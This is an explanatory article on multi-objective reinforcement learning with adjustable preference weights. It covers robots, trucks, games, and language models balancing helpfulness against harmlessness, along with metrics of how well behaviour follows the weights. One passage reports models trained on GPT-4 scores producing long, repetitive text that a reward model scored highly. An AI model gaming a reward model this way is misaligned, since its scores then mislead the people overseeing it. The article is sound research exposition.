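Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, compared applying the weights to the rewards, the advantages and the clipped losses. They trained simulated humanoid robots to walk with adjustable energy use, arm swing, foot height, step width and smoothness. Each training run lasted 1.2 billion steps. In one simulation framework, weighting the rewards gave the highest hypervolume, 0.316, against 0.109 for advantages and 0.103 for losses. In another framework, it gave the lowest, 0.238, against 0.298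 for advantages and 0.290 for losses.

The first result is hard to reconcile with the idea that early weighting mainly destroys useful information. The frameworks also used different robots and motion data, so we can't tell from these experiments why the order changed. In both frameworks, weighting advantages and weighting losses gave similar results, as we would expect if clipping rarely made a difference.

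### Ignored weights and rare weights

A network can also settle on one safe compromise and ignore the weights. To discourage this, Ambadkar and colleagues add a penalty that compares the network's behaviour at the weights w with its behaviour at slightly different weights w′:

penalty = E[(KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁)²]

KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and α sets how much behaviour should change for a given change in the weights. The penalty applies when the network's behaviour changes too little or too much. With this penalty and late weighting, Ambadkar and colleagues beat earlier methods on hypervolume and expected utility in benchmarks with up to nine objectives.

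The penalty can conflict with the goal of maximising a weighted sum. Policy B is best for the delivery robot at weights of both 0.45 and 0.55, so if the penalty makes the network's policies at those weights differ, at least one of them must be worse than B.

Training also draws some weights rarely, so the network gets little practice with them. Researchers often draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random numbers that add up to 1. If every weighting is equally likely, the chance that a particular objective gets more than 0.9 of the weight is 10% with two objectives, 1% with three and 0.01% with five. A selector who cares about almost nothing except energy use would then need behaviour that the five-objective robot had practised in about one episode in 10,000. Huang and colleagues used a setting that favours unequal weights, which raises the chance to about 0.4% but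 leaves less practice with balanced weights.

### A smoother way to score policies

Weighted sums cause a problem even for a perfectly trained network. At a weight of 5/7, policies A and B both score 7.43, and so does every random mixture of the two, so the best result can have a safety score anywhere from 1 to 6. The network also has to learn the sudden jump from B to A at 5/7.

Kubo and colleagues replace the weighted sum with the smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation:

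u(V, w) = −τ log Σᵢ exp(wᵢ(Iᵢ − Vᵢ)/τ)

Here V is the policy's value vector, I is an ideal point that no policy can exceed on any objective, and τ is a positive smoothing parameter. As τ shrinks towards zero, u approaches the ordinary Tchebycheff score, which counts only the largest weighted shortfall. With a larger τ, the smaller shortfalls also count.

Suppose that the robot may choose policies at random, that the ideal is (10, 10) and that τ = 1. The best results, as (task, safety), are:

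| Weight on task | Weighted sum | Smooth Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 10) | (2.48, 9.15) |
| 0.3 | (1, 10) | (4.45, 8.03) |
| 0.4 | (8, 6) | (6.05, 7.11) |
| 0.5 | (8, 6) | (7.44, 6.32) |
| 0.6 | (8, 6) | (8, 6) |
| 0.7 | (8, 6) | (8.09, 5.77) |
| 0.8 | (10, 1) | (8.98, 3.56) |

The weighted sum gives three different results, and the smooth version fills the gaps between them by mixing policies at random. The smooth version would therefore not suit a patient or customer who objects to a random choice. Its weights also no longer work as exchange rates between the objectives. At a weight of 0.2, a selector who valued results by the weighted sum would get 7.8 from the smooth version and 8.2 from policy E.

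Kubo and colleagues prove that when every weight is above zero, exactly one value vector is best, and it is Pareto-optimal. Maximising u is the same as minimising the sum of exponentials inside the logarithm. That sum is shaped like a bowl, and random mixing ensures that the achievable value vectors form a region without dents or holes, so the sum has a single lowest point in that region. They also prove that every Pareto-optimal value vector is best for some weights.

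Their third result is that the best value vector varies continuously with the weights, as long as every weight stays above some minimum δ. A small change in the weights changes the best value vector by at most a constant times the size of that change. The constant in their proof can be very large. For the delivery robot with an ideal point of (11, 11), τ = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is about 22 million, although no score varies by more than 9. The theorem rules out jumps, but the constant is too large to guarantee that a small change in the weights has a small effect.

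### Updating the policy

A single set of reward weights can't find these mixtures, because at a tie it accepts any of them. Kubo and colleagues therefore recalculate the reward weights after each update. At step k, the algorithm evaluates the current policy's value vector V and computes a new weight for each objective:

gᵢ = wᵢ exp(wᵢ(Iᵢ − Vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ(Iⱼ − Vⱼ)/τ)

An objective with a larger shortfall gets more weight. If the robot is running policy B and the selector's weights are equal, the weighted shortfalls are 1 on task and 2 on safety, so safety counts about 2.7 times as much as task in the next update. The process settles at (7.44, 6.32), where safety counts 1.75 times as much. That ratio matches the trade-off between B and E, where giving up 7 points of task gains 4 points of safety.

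The algorithm uses g to turn the reward vector into a single reward and then solves

Q(s, a) = g · r(s, a) + γ E[α log Σ_b πₖ(b | s′) exp(Q(s′, b)/α)]

This is the usual calculation of future reward with a charge for departing from the current policy πₖ, and α sets the size of the charge. The new policy multiplies each old probability by a factor that grows with Q:

πₖ₊₁(a | s) ∝ πₖ(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/α)

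The symbol ∝ means that the algorithm rescales the results so that the probabilities in each state add up to 1. After k updates, the gap between the current value of u and the best possible value is at most a constant divided by k, which is written O(1/k).

These proofs cover only tabular problems, where the algorithm can list every state and action and calculate exactly. Kubo and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks may fail in ways the theory doesn't describe. Their network version estimates the ideal point from the highest rewards seen so far. It also computes g from the critic's prediction at each state, whereas the theory uses the policy's average result over the whole task.

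### Results on eight benchmark tasks

Kubo and colleagues tested the network version on eight tasks with discrete actions from MO-Gymnasium, a public collection of multi-objective problems. Each method had 2 million training steps and eight runs per task. They ranked six methods on each task and averaged the ranks, so a lower average is better.

| Method | Hypervolume rank | Expected utility rank |
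|---|---|---|
| Kubo and colleagues' full method | 1.75 | 3.12 |
| Smooth scoring without the charge for departing from the old policy | 3.00 | 3.50 |
| PreCo, an earlier single-network method | 3.75 | 3.38 |
| C-MORL | 4.12 | 3.62 |
| CAPQL, weighted sum with a bonus for randomness | 4.12 | 3.50 |
| Plain weighted sum | 4.25 | 3.88 |

The lead on hypervolume is clear. On expected utility, the methods are hard to separate because the margins of error are about 0.5 ranks or more. The full method came first on only one of the eight tasks. Expected utility scores policies by weighted sums, which the smooth method doesn't aim to maximise.

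The results also varied a great deal between tasks. In Minecart, the full method had a hypervolume of 65, while the plain weighted sum had zero. In a spacecraft-landing task, the full method had an expected utility of −8.6, while the plain weighted sum had 12.1.

### Humanoid robots

In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to control the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In one task, the robot gets up from the floor and must trade off saving energy against withstanding pushes. In the other, it walks and must trade off long strides against staying on course when pushed.

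Li and colleagues let the selector's weights affect only the two competing objectives. Rewards for the task itself keep a fixed weight:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + A_task

This makes it harder for a selector to choose weights that stop the robot from standing up, although Li and colleagues warn that too large an energy penalty can still prevent it from standing. The actor blends the outputs of five smaller networks using a fixed formula based on the weights, so similar weights always produce similar blends. The formula works only for two objectives.

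They trained each policy in 4,096 simulations running in parallel on one graphics card, then tested it in 1,000 simulations per setting. The results for getting up were:

| Weight on energy | Weight on withstanding pushes | Energy used (J) | Stayed standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 463 | 62% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 481 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 518 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 583 | 92% |
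| 0 | 1 | 666 | 97% |

The network with equal weights used less energy and stayed standing more often than an existing controller with fixed weights, which used 550 J and stayed standing 69% of the time. In the walking task, as the average stride increased from 0.42 to 0.79 metres, the average deviation from the intended path rose from 0.23 to 0.85 metres.

To check whether training one network for all weights made it worse at each of them, Li and colleagues also trained separate policies for particular weights. The single network performed about as well. When they reversed the weights during a run, the robot changed its behaviour without falling. With the energy-saving setting, the physical robot stood up with little effort but soon lost its balance when pushed, while at the other extreme it withstood the same pushes.

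### Heavy trucks

Pathare and colleagues combined weight-conditioned PPO with corner weights. In each of 100 rounds, the algorithm trained the truck's network for 10,000 steps. About half the time it used the corner weight with the largest estimated room for improvement, and the other half it used earlier weights to keep the network from forgetting them. The estimate is based on generalised policy improvement, which needs a value for every action. PPO doesn't learn these values, so Pathare and colleagues used the actor's probabilities instead. The original guarantee that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored one doesn't apply to this version.

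Every second, the network chooses among eight high-level actions, such as changing lane or raising the target speed by 1 metre per second. Conventional controllers carry out the chosen action, and a fixed rule blocks any lane change that would leave too small a gap. When Pathare and colleagues removed the rule, the network produced fewer collision-free policies.

They also calculated that the cheapest constant speed on an empty 3-kilometre road is 24 metres per second, which costs €3.68 in energy and driver's pay. The cheapest learned policy that completed the trip averaged about 21 metres per second and cost €3.74.

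On the empty road, two of the policies on the learned front crawled at less than 2 metres per second and covered under 400 metres before the time limit, so they never arrived. Crawling can be the best policy for some weights. It costs about €0.16 in energy and €2.79 in driver's pay, while a typical completed trip costs €1.76 in energy and €1.98 in driver's pay and earns €4.41 on arrival. With weights of 0.2 on safety (which includes the arrival payment), 0.1 on driver's pay and 0.7 on energy, and ignoring discounting, crawling scores −0.39 and completing the trip scores −0.55. Pathare and colleagues let the selector change the weight on the arrival payment, whereas Li and colleagues kept the robot's basic task outside the selector's control.

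## Can language models be adjusted in the same way?

A language model fits the definition of a policy. The state is the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward usually arrives when the response is complete. Much of the research treats helpfulness and harmlessness as competing objectives, because refusing to answer a question is often safest but least useful. Since 2023, researchers have developed several ways to change the balance between them without training a new model each time.

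### Scoring text

A simulator can measure how far a robot has walked, but no instrument measures how helpful an answer is. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually another language model, to estimate it. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the reward model R to reduce

loss = −log σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the response people preferred, y₂ is the other response, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.05 when the preferred response is 3 points ahead.

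Each objective can have its own reward model. *Conditioned Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) scored summaries on word overlap with a reference summary, on factuality and on overall quality, using learned models for the last two. The factuality model gave higher scores to short summaries, while the other two scores were higher for long ones. Someone who put more weight on factuality would therefore also get shorter summaries.

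Training then adjusts the language model π to increase

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The last term penalizes drift from the starting model π₀. Without it, the model may learn to produce odd text that the reward models happen to score highly. Each training run is expensive, so training a separate model for every combination of weights is rarely practical.

### Averaging specialised models

In *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), the number of runs falls to one per objective. The method copies a pretrained model once for each reward and trains each copy on that reward alone. The user then sets the weights λ, and the system averages the copies' parameters, the adjustable numbers inside each network:

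θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …

The result is a single model of the ordinary size, so it writes as fast as any one of the copies.

Averaging does not work for networks trained separately from scratch, but these copies all start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it. Rame and colleagues found that averaging such copies gives a model whose score on each reward is at least the average of the copies' scores. If one copy scores 2 on factuality and the other scores 0, an equal blend should score at least 1.

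They tested this on LLaMA-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using one reward for the completeness of a summary and another for its factuality. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news articles, training a separate model for each weighting did better than averaging, with 0.340 against 0.367. On Reddit posts, averaging was slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186.

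A blend can still miss a good compromise that no specialist has learned. Wang and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose two rewards are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). With equal weights, the third response scores 0.75 and the others score 0.5. But a model trained on only one of the rewards, without a drift penalty, learns never to give the third response. In their test, averaging the parameters of two specialists did not find it.

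### Training the copies together

Wang and colleagues' conditional language policy also averages parameters, but it trains the copies jointly. At each step, the algorithm draws a prompt and random weights, averages the copies with those weights, and generates a response with the blended model. It then scores the response with the same weights and updates all the copies. The method applies the weight-conditioned training used for robots to the parameters themselves. It found the compromise response in the example above. The user can also adjust the drift penalty after training.

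Keeping a full copy of the model for each reward takes a lot of memory. Wang and colleagues found that copying only the attention layers, the parts of the network that relate words to one another, worked nearly as well and needed about 20% of the extra memory. With three rewards, the jointly trained model did better than rewarded soups at intermediate weights. Rewarded soups did better when all the weight was on one reward, because the soup is then the specialist for that reward.

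These experiments used small models, mostly with 220 million parameters. In a test with a 770-million-parameter model, another language model judged summaries of 2,000 articles. The version that copied the attention layers had a win rate 9.5% higher than rewarded soups and 16.5% higher than a single model that read the weights in its prompt.

Wang and colleagues consider the computation needed to average parameters small because the system averages once, before it starts writing. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, object that a service may receive different weights on the objectives with every question and would then have to build a new blend each time. Which view applies depends on how often the weights change.

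### Writing the balance into the prompt

*Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model without reinforcement learning. It scores every response in an existing dataset with each reward model, writes the scores into the prompt, and trains the language model to reproduce the response. The language model learns what an answer with, for example, a helpfulness score of 1.2 and a harmlessness score of −0.5 tends to look like.

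Such datasets contain few responses that are excellent on any objective. In a second stage, the method therefore prompts the model for responses with very high scores and discards those that fall below a threshold on every objective. It then trains the model on the remaining responses and good examples from the original data.

The user still sets weights, and a formula turns them into scores to request. With N objectives, the system requests the highest score in the data for every objective whose weight is at least 1/N. For the others, it requests

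min + N wᵢ (max − min)

Suppose both scores range from −2 to 2, and the weights are 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness. The target scores in the prompt are then 2 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness. With equal weights, both targets are 2, even if no response could achieve both.

The method trains one model, and Yang and colleagues report that it used about 10% of the computing time needed to train separate models by reinforcement learning. It also gave a better front than rewarded soups on tasks that included helpfulness, harmlessness and humour.

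Gupta and colleagues put the weights in the prompt, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. At each training step, the model writes two responses, and the one with the higher weighted reward score counts as better. Direct preference optimisation then makes the better response more likely and the other less likely. As in weight-conditioned PPO, the same experience can lead to opposite updates under different weights.

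How well a model can be adjusted depends heavily on the weights used in training. When Gupta and colleagues mostly drew extreme weights in the helpfulness and harmlessness task, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless, but not to balance the two. When they mostly drew balanced weights for summaries, the model gave much the same balance at every setting.

### Combining models while they write

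*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) introduced MOD, a method that needs no further training if a specialised model already exists for each objective. Each model takes the same text as input and gives a probability for every possible next token. MOD combines these probabilities according to the weights the user gives the objectives, then picks a token from the result.

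The usual rule multiplies the probabilities after raising each to the power of its weight:

p ∝ p₁^λ₁ × p₂^λ₂ × …

The rule follows from the drift penalty. The best model for a reward R multiplies the starting model's probability of each response by exp(R/β). Multiplying the specialists' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, therefore adds their weighted rewards inside the exponential, which gives the best model for the weighted sum. *MAVIS* (2025) notes that the rule is particularly simple when KL measures the drift.

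In the three-response example, suppose that the starting model finds all three responses equally likely and that β = 0.25.

| Response | Rewards | First specialist | Second specialist | Combined with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 72% | 1% | 21% |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1% | 72% | 21% |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.75) | 27% | 27% | 58% |

The combination favors the compromise because the penalty leaves the third response some probability in both specialists. With β = 0.01, each specialist would give it less than one chance in ten billion. The rule would still hold for perfect specialists, but a tiny training error could make the combination miss the third response. Wang and colleagues prove that the possible loss grows as the specialists' probabilities overlap less.

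The rule is also exact only for complete responses, but the system applies it one token at a time. The paper that introduced MOD acknowledges that this may lower quality. Running several models takes longer, and Wang and colleagues found that a similar method with two models took nearly twice as long to generate text. A variant in *LLMdoctor* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and guides each token with separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

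### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Gupta and colleagues compared methods on PaLM 2, a Google language model, with roughly equal computing budgets. One task balanced helpfulness against harmlessness, and the other balanced the factuality of summaries against their quality. Their method achieved better trade-offs than rewarded soups, rewards-in-context and reinforcement learning with weights in the prompt. Rewards-in-context offered a wide range of trade-offs early in training but did not improve after that.

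The exception was a soup whose specialists were also trained with direct preference optimisation. It reached the highest score on each objective, but its compromises were worse because each specialist did badly on the other objective.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026) ran a broader comparison on newer models in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of extra parameters (an adapter) for each objective. As in conditional language policy, the weights that blend the adapters also weight the rewards during training. They tested it on helpfulness and harmlessness, and on school maths problems with instructions such as "use at most 40 words". The table gives hypervolume, where higher is better.

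| Task and model | LambdaMix | Weights in prompt | Averaged specialists | Router between specialists | Five separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful/harmless, Olmo 3 7B | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Helpful/harmless, Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Helpful/harmless, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Helpful/harmless, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
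| Maths/instructions, Olmo 3 7B | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Maths/instructions, Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Maths/instructions, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Maths/instructions, Qwen3.6-27B | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The last column gives the better of two sets of models, each trained at five fixed weights. LambdaMix does best on all three Qwen models, and the router, a network that learns which specialised adapters to use, does best on Olmo. In training, LambdaMix and the prompt method each generated 32,000 responses, averaging specialists 64,000, the router 96,000 and the five separate models 160,000.

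LambdaMix also responded more strongly to the weights. On Qwen3.5-9B, changing them moved average helpfulness by 1.93 points, compared with 0.51 for averaged specialists and 0.30 for weights in the prompt. This seems to be because LambdaMix varies the blend and the reward weights together during training. When Karouzos and Aletras varied only one of them, helpfulness moved by less than 0.15.

The advantage did not fully hold on a third task, in which the model rewrote online comments to hide personal details while keeping the wording. On Qwen3.5-9B, the standard version of LambdaMix scored 0.39, while averaged specialists scored 0.42. A version of LambdaMix that did not put the rewards on a common scale scored 0.44.

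The two comparisons disagree about putting the weights in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues got their best results this way, while Karouzos and Aletras found that models trained this way barely responded to the weights. Training time may explain part of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the prompt method took 60,000 steps to become adjustable and conditional language policy took 10,000, whereas Karouzos and Aletras trained for only 500 updates. Their prompt method also had half as many trainable parameters as LambdaMix. Neither comparison included MOD, so its ranking against the newer methods is unclear.

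### Imperfect and overlapping rewards

The delivery robot's task and safety scores were given, but the scores for language models can be wrong in ways that look like trade-offs. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) paired helpfulness with other objectives and trained a separate model for each of several weightings of the two objectives. Before training, they measured how strongly the two scores correlated across the starting model's responses. They also counted how often the two objectives favoured different responses in the training data.

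| Second objective | Correlation with helpfulness | Pairs in conflict | Weights at which both scores rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 3% | all |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 7% | all |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 20% | two |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | one |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | none |
| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | none |

The first five rows use scores from human raters. Correctness and helpfulness hardly conflict, so one well-trained model can do well on both. Tsoi and Dönmez argue that offering a choice between them would therefore be misleading. Brevity conflicts with helpfulness, and the weights for that pair produced a clear trade-off.

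Truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, whose scores all came from GPT-4, do not fit the pattern. The models trained on these scores wrote up to about 970 words per answer, and in some cases more than 95% of the answers repeated a four-word phrase. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with limits on repetition, the answers were less than half as long on average, and the scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from long, repetitive text. However, the same reward model scored both versions, so it is unclear whether the shorter answers were better or just suited that model.

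Tsoi and Dönmez also tested whether averaging could replace training at a new weight. They trained models at weights 0.2 apart, averaged each neighbouring pair, and compared the result with a model trained at the midpoint. The average difference was 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harmlessness. Using the nearest trained model instead gave differences of 1.06 and 2.32. Averaging was better overall, but it was far off on helpfulness at a weight of 0.9. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

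Adding objectives would require more data. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a system based on one well-known psychological theory of human values would need ten objectives, more than most algorithms can handle efficiently. They also consider suitable human feedback to be scarce. One dataset they praise has separate ratings for qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity, but it is entirely in English.

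### Preferences in words

People usually state a preference in words, such as "keep it short", but these methods take numerical weights. Something has to translate the request, and an agent that does this may misread it. Karouzos and Aletras assume that the user supplies the weights, and mention separate methods that infer them from prompts.

The maths task shows why the translation is hard. Raising the weight on correct answers from 0 to 1 increased Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy from 47% to 95%, but reduced the share of instructions it followed from 98% to 75%. Someone who asks for a solution in at most 40 words probably wants a correct answer that stays within the limit, and may not know that there is a trade-off.

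A weight also describes the model's average behavior over many prompts, and a single answer can depart from that average. Karouzos and Aletras asked Qwen3.5-9B about manipulative marketing techniques at three settings. With no weight on helpfulness, the model declined and suggested ethical marketing instead. With equal weights, it explained how sellers create a sense of scarcity and warned against faking it. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described how a high "original" price makes a discount look better. The reward model's harmlessness scores for these answers were 10.6, 5.8 and 7.8. Moving from equal weights to full weight on helpfulness therefore raised the score for this prompt, although average harmlessness fell across the test set.

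None of these papers documents a leading developer offering users such weights. Google researchers worked on conditional language policy and on Gupta and colleagues' method, but both papers describe experiments, not a product. *A Taxonomy of Multi-Objective Alignment Techniques for Large Language Models* (Paunova, 2025) surveys 47 methods and concludes that training on a single objective still dominates in practice. Developers may use adjustable weights internally without saying so publicly.

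## Does changing the weights change behaviour as intended?

Raising the weight on task from 0.4 to 0.6 would not change a perfectly trained delivery robot's behaviour, because policy B is best at both weights. A selector might expect somewhat more deliveries, but the robot's behaviour changes only in jumps, at 4/11, where deliveries rise from 1 to 8, and at 5/7. These jumps follow from maximising a weighted sum, so a wide range of weights with no change in behaviour doesn't prove that a system has failed to learn the weights.

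Kubo and colleagues' smooth scoring rule avoids these jumps. They also prove that, in small problems solved exactly, the policy varies continuously with the weights after every update, so stopping training early doesn't cause jumps either.

### Units and importance

The switching points also depend on the units of each objective. They would change if an engineer recorded the same safety results on a scale of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, and left everything else alone.

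| Safety scale | Weight on task where B replaces E | Weight on task where A replaces B | Best policy at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | A |
| 0 to 10 | 0.36 | 0.71 | B |
| 0 to 100 | 0.85 | 0.96 | E |

Equal weights don't mean equal importance, because with equal weights the robot's task score is 10, 8 or 1, depending on a choice of units unrelated to parcels or accidents.

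Real reward sizes can differ by much more than this. In one of the video games that de las Heras Molins and colleagues used, destroying an enemy tower earns 4.53 and gaining experience earns 0.00169, so at equal weights, destroying one tower counts as much as gaining experience about 2,700 times. How much each objective matters over a whole game also depends on how often each event happens, which a selector is unlikely to know.

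A common remedy is to put every objective on the same scale. *MORAL* (2022) describes a system that learns weights from people's choices and divides each reward by the total that a reference policy earns on it. Without this step, a single choice could rule out many plausible weights only because one reward has large numbers. In *GraphAllocBench*, a set of simulated city-planning problems, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide each objective by the highest value seen so far in training.

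That makes the meaning of a weight depend on what training has found. Suppose the robot's training has not yet found policy A, so the best task score so far is 8. Dividing task scores by 8 and safety scores by 10 puts the switch from E to B at a weight of 0.31. Once training finds A, the switch moves to 0.36. At a weight of 0.33, the best policy would therefore be B before the discovery and E afterwards. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the moving scale can make training less stable, though they say the agent eventually learns the best behaviour.

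Rewards on the same scale can still differ in difficulty. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained language models on several rewards at once and found that when one objective was much easier, the model often concentrated on it whatever the weights. Raising the weight on the harder objective helped only if the increase was large, and sometimes not even then. They then gave the model the easier reward only when its score on the harder one reached a threshold. A maths model could, for example, earn its reward for brevity only by answering correctly. With this condition, behaviour followed the weights more closely, but the designer had to decide before training which objective came first.

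### Measuring controllability

De las Heras Molins and colleagues define controllability as the degree to which changes in the weights produce the desired changes in behaviour. They measure it separately for each objective, by running the agent at many weightings and comparing its results with the weights. For each objective d, they rank the weightings by the weight on d, rank them again by the result on d, and calculate

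ρ = cov(R(W), R(V)) / (σ(R(W)) σ(R(V)))

W is the list of weights on the objective, V is the list of results, R replaces each number by its rank, cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation. The formula is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the result always rises with the weight, −1 if it always falls, and about 0 if the two have no consistent relationship.

A perfectly trained delivery robot, tested at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, would score 0.94 on both objectives, short of 1 only because several weights share each policy. The measure uses only the order of the results, not their size, so a robot whose task score rose steadily from 8.0 to 8.1 over the eleven settings would score 1, even though a selector would hardly notice the difference.

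### Three games

The three games were Tetris, a version of Snake in which 256 snakes share a grid, and a battle game (MOBA) in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. In each game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues compared an agent that receives the weights with two that don't. One trained on a fixed reward, and the other under changing weights that it wasn't given. They trained 30 agents per method in each game, kept the best run, and tested it with 30 evenly spaced weightings.

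| Game | Measure | Fixed reward | Weights hidden | Weights given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Hypervolume | 1.33 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| MOBA | Expected utility | 2.31 | 1.65 | 1.69 |
| Snake | Hypervolume | 1.17 | 0.31 | 1.02 |
| Snake | Expected utility | 1.99 | 1.76 | 1.97 |
| Tetris | Hypervolume | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Tetris | Expected utility | 5.68 | 5.71 | 5.82 |

In MOBA and Snake, the fixed-reward agent scored highest on both measures, although nobody can adjust it. It generally reached better results, while the agent that received the weights reached a wider range of results.

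The rank correlations for the agent that received the weights were very uneven:

| Game | First objective | Second objective | Third objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | clearing several lines at once: 0.87 | dropping pieces quickly: 0.73 | rotating pieces: 0.70 |
| Snake | avoiding collisions: 0.96 | eating food: −0.16 | eating dead snakes: −0.66 |
| MOBA | gaining experience: 0.74 | avoiding death: 0.52 | destroying towers: 0.06 |

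In Tetris, changing each of the three weights changed behaviour as intended. In MOBA, raising the weight on towers had no consistent effect. The tower reward is so large that the agent may pursue towers at almost any weight, in which case raising the weight would change little.

The −0.66 in Snake is worse than no response, because raising the weight on eating dead snakes usually makes the snake eat fewer of them. Someone who wants it to eat more would naturally respond by raising the weight again, which tends to make the result worse.

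In a fixed environment, raising the weight on an objective cannot make a perfectly trained policy do worse on it. Suppose the delivery robot delivered less after the weight on task was raised. The new policy could only be better overall if it were safer. But at the old, lower weight on task, the extra safety would have counted for more and the lost deliveries for less, so the new policy would have been better there too, and the old policy was not optimal. The same argument works with three objectives if the other two weights stay in proportion.

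In Snake, the supply of dead snakes depends on what the other snakes do, so the environment isn't fixed. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem with the reward design. Eating a dead snake gives a reward of 0.01, while a collision gives a penalty of 1. Even with a weight of 0.9 on dead snakes and 0.05 on collisions, the penalty for one collision cancels the reward from five or six dead snakes. That could explain why behaviour responds weakly to the weights, but it doesn't explain why it changes in the opposite direction.

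These correlations describe one agent per game, chosen because it played best. De las Heras Molins and colleagues don't report how much the correlations vary among the 30 runs, so another agent trained the same way might respond differently.

### What the usual scores miss

Four versions of the delivery robot show how the standard measures can go wrong. The first follows the weights perfectly. The second has learned them backwards, so it behaves at a weight of 0.9 as it should at 0.1. The third always runs B. The fourth follows the weights but has learned only A and E.

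| Robot | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Average score at the weights given | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the weights | 54 | 8.01 | 8.01 | 0.94 |
| Reversed | 54 | 8.01 | 4.04 | −0.94 |
| Always B | 48 | 7.00 | 7.00 | undefined |
| Only A and E | 19 | 7.75 | 7.75 | 0.87 |

Hypervolume depends only on which results the robot can produce, so the reversed robot gets a perfect score, and the robot that always runs B scores far higher than the one that responds to the weights with A and E. The reversed robot also gets a perfect score on expected utility, because that metric uses the best policy in the set for each weighting, even if the weights produced a different one.

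That assumption is reasonable when a person or program picks a policy from a list of known results. Either could also run a weight-conditioned network at many settings, record what happens, and choose from that record. The reversed robot would then be harmless. The assumption fails when someone sets the weights and trusts the network to behave as intended.

*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) uses a version of expected utility that credits only the policy that the weights produced, as in the fourth column. This version exposes the reversed robot, but it still gives the robot that always runs B 7.00 out of a possible 8.01, so a high score doesn't show that the weights have any effect.

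A training penalty that makes behaviour differ when the weights differ, such as that of Ambadkar and colleagues, doesn't ensure that behaviour changes as intended either. The penalty depends on how much behaviour changes, not in which direction, so the reversed robot would satisfy it as well as the first robot would.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, report significantly better controllability than existing methods on tasks with up to six objectives. According to de las Heras Molins and colleagues, the 2025 paper measures controllability by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the list of results points in the same direction as the list of weights. Over the eleven settings, the robot that always runs B would average 0.86 and the robot that follows the weights 0.98. In Snake, the agent that received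 the weights and the fixed-reward agent both scored 0.78. Cosine similarity is therefore weak evidence of the improvement, since agents that ignore the weights can also score highly, though the improvement may well be real.

### From small problems to large ones

On small problems, changing the weights often changes behaviour as intended. *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation* (2026) tests envelope Q-learning on a task that trades achievement against energy use. Over 200,000 episodes at eleven weightings, intermediate weights gave intermediate results.

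Jiang and colleagues tested larger problems in a simulated city, where an agent adds or removes one unit of production at a time to meet demands that compete for limited resources. They varied each objective's weight from 0 to 1 and measured the rank correlation between the weight and that objective's result. They then rescaled the correlation into an ordering score, where 0.5 means no association and 1 means perfect order. All four methods they compared scored at least 0.93 on the simplest problem, but envelope Q-learning scored 0.49 on one of the harder ones, which is no better than ignoring the weights.

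On the largest problems, which have 100 demands, 100 resources and five objectives, Jiang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with graph networks, which take the links between demands and resources into account. The table shows the ordinary network and the graph network that had the highest hypervolume.

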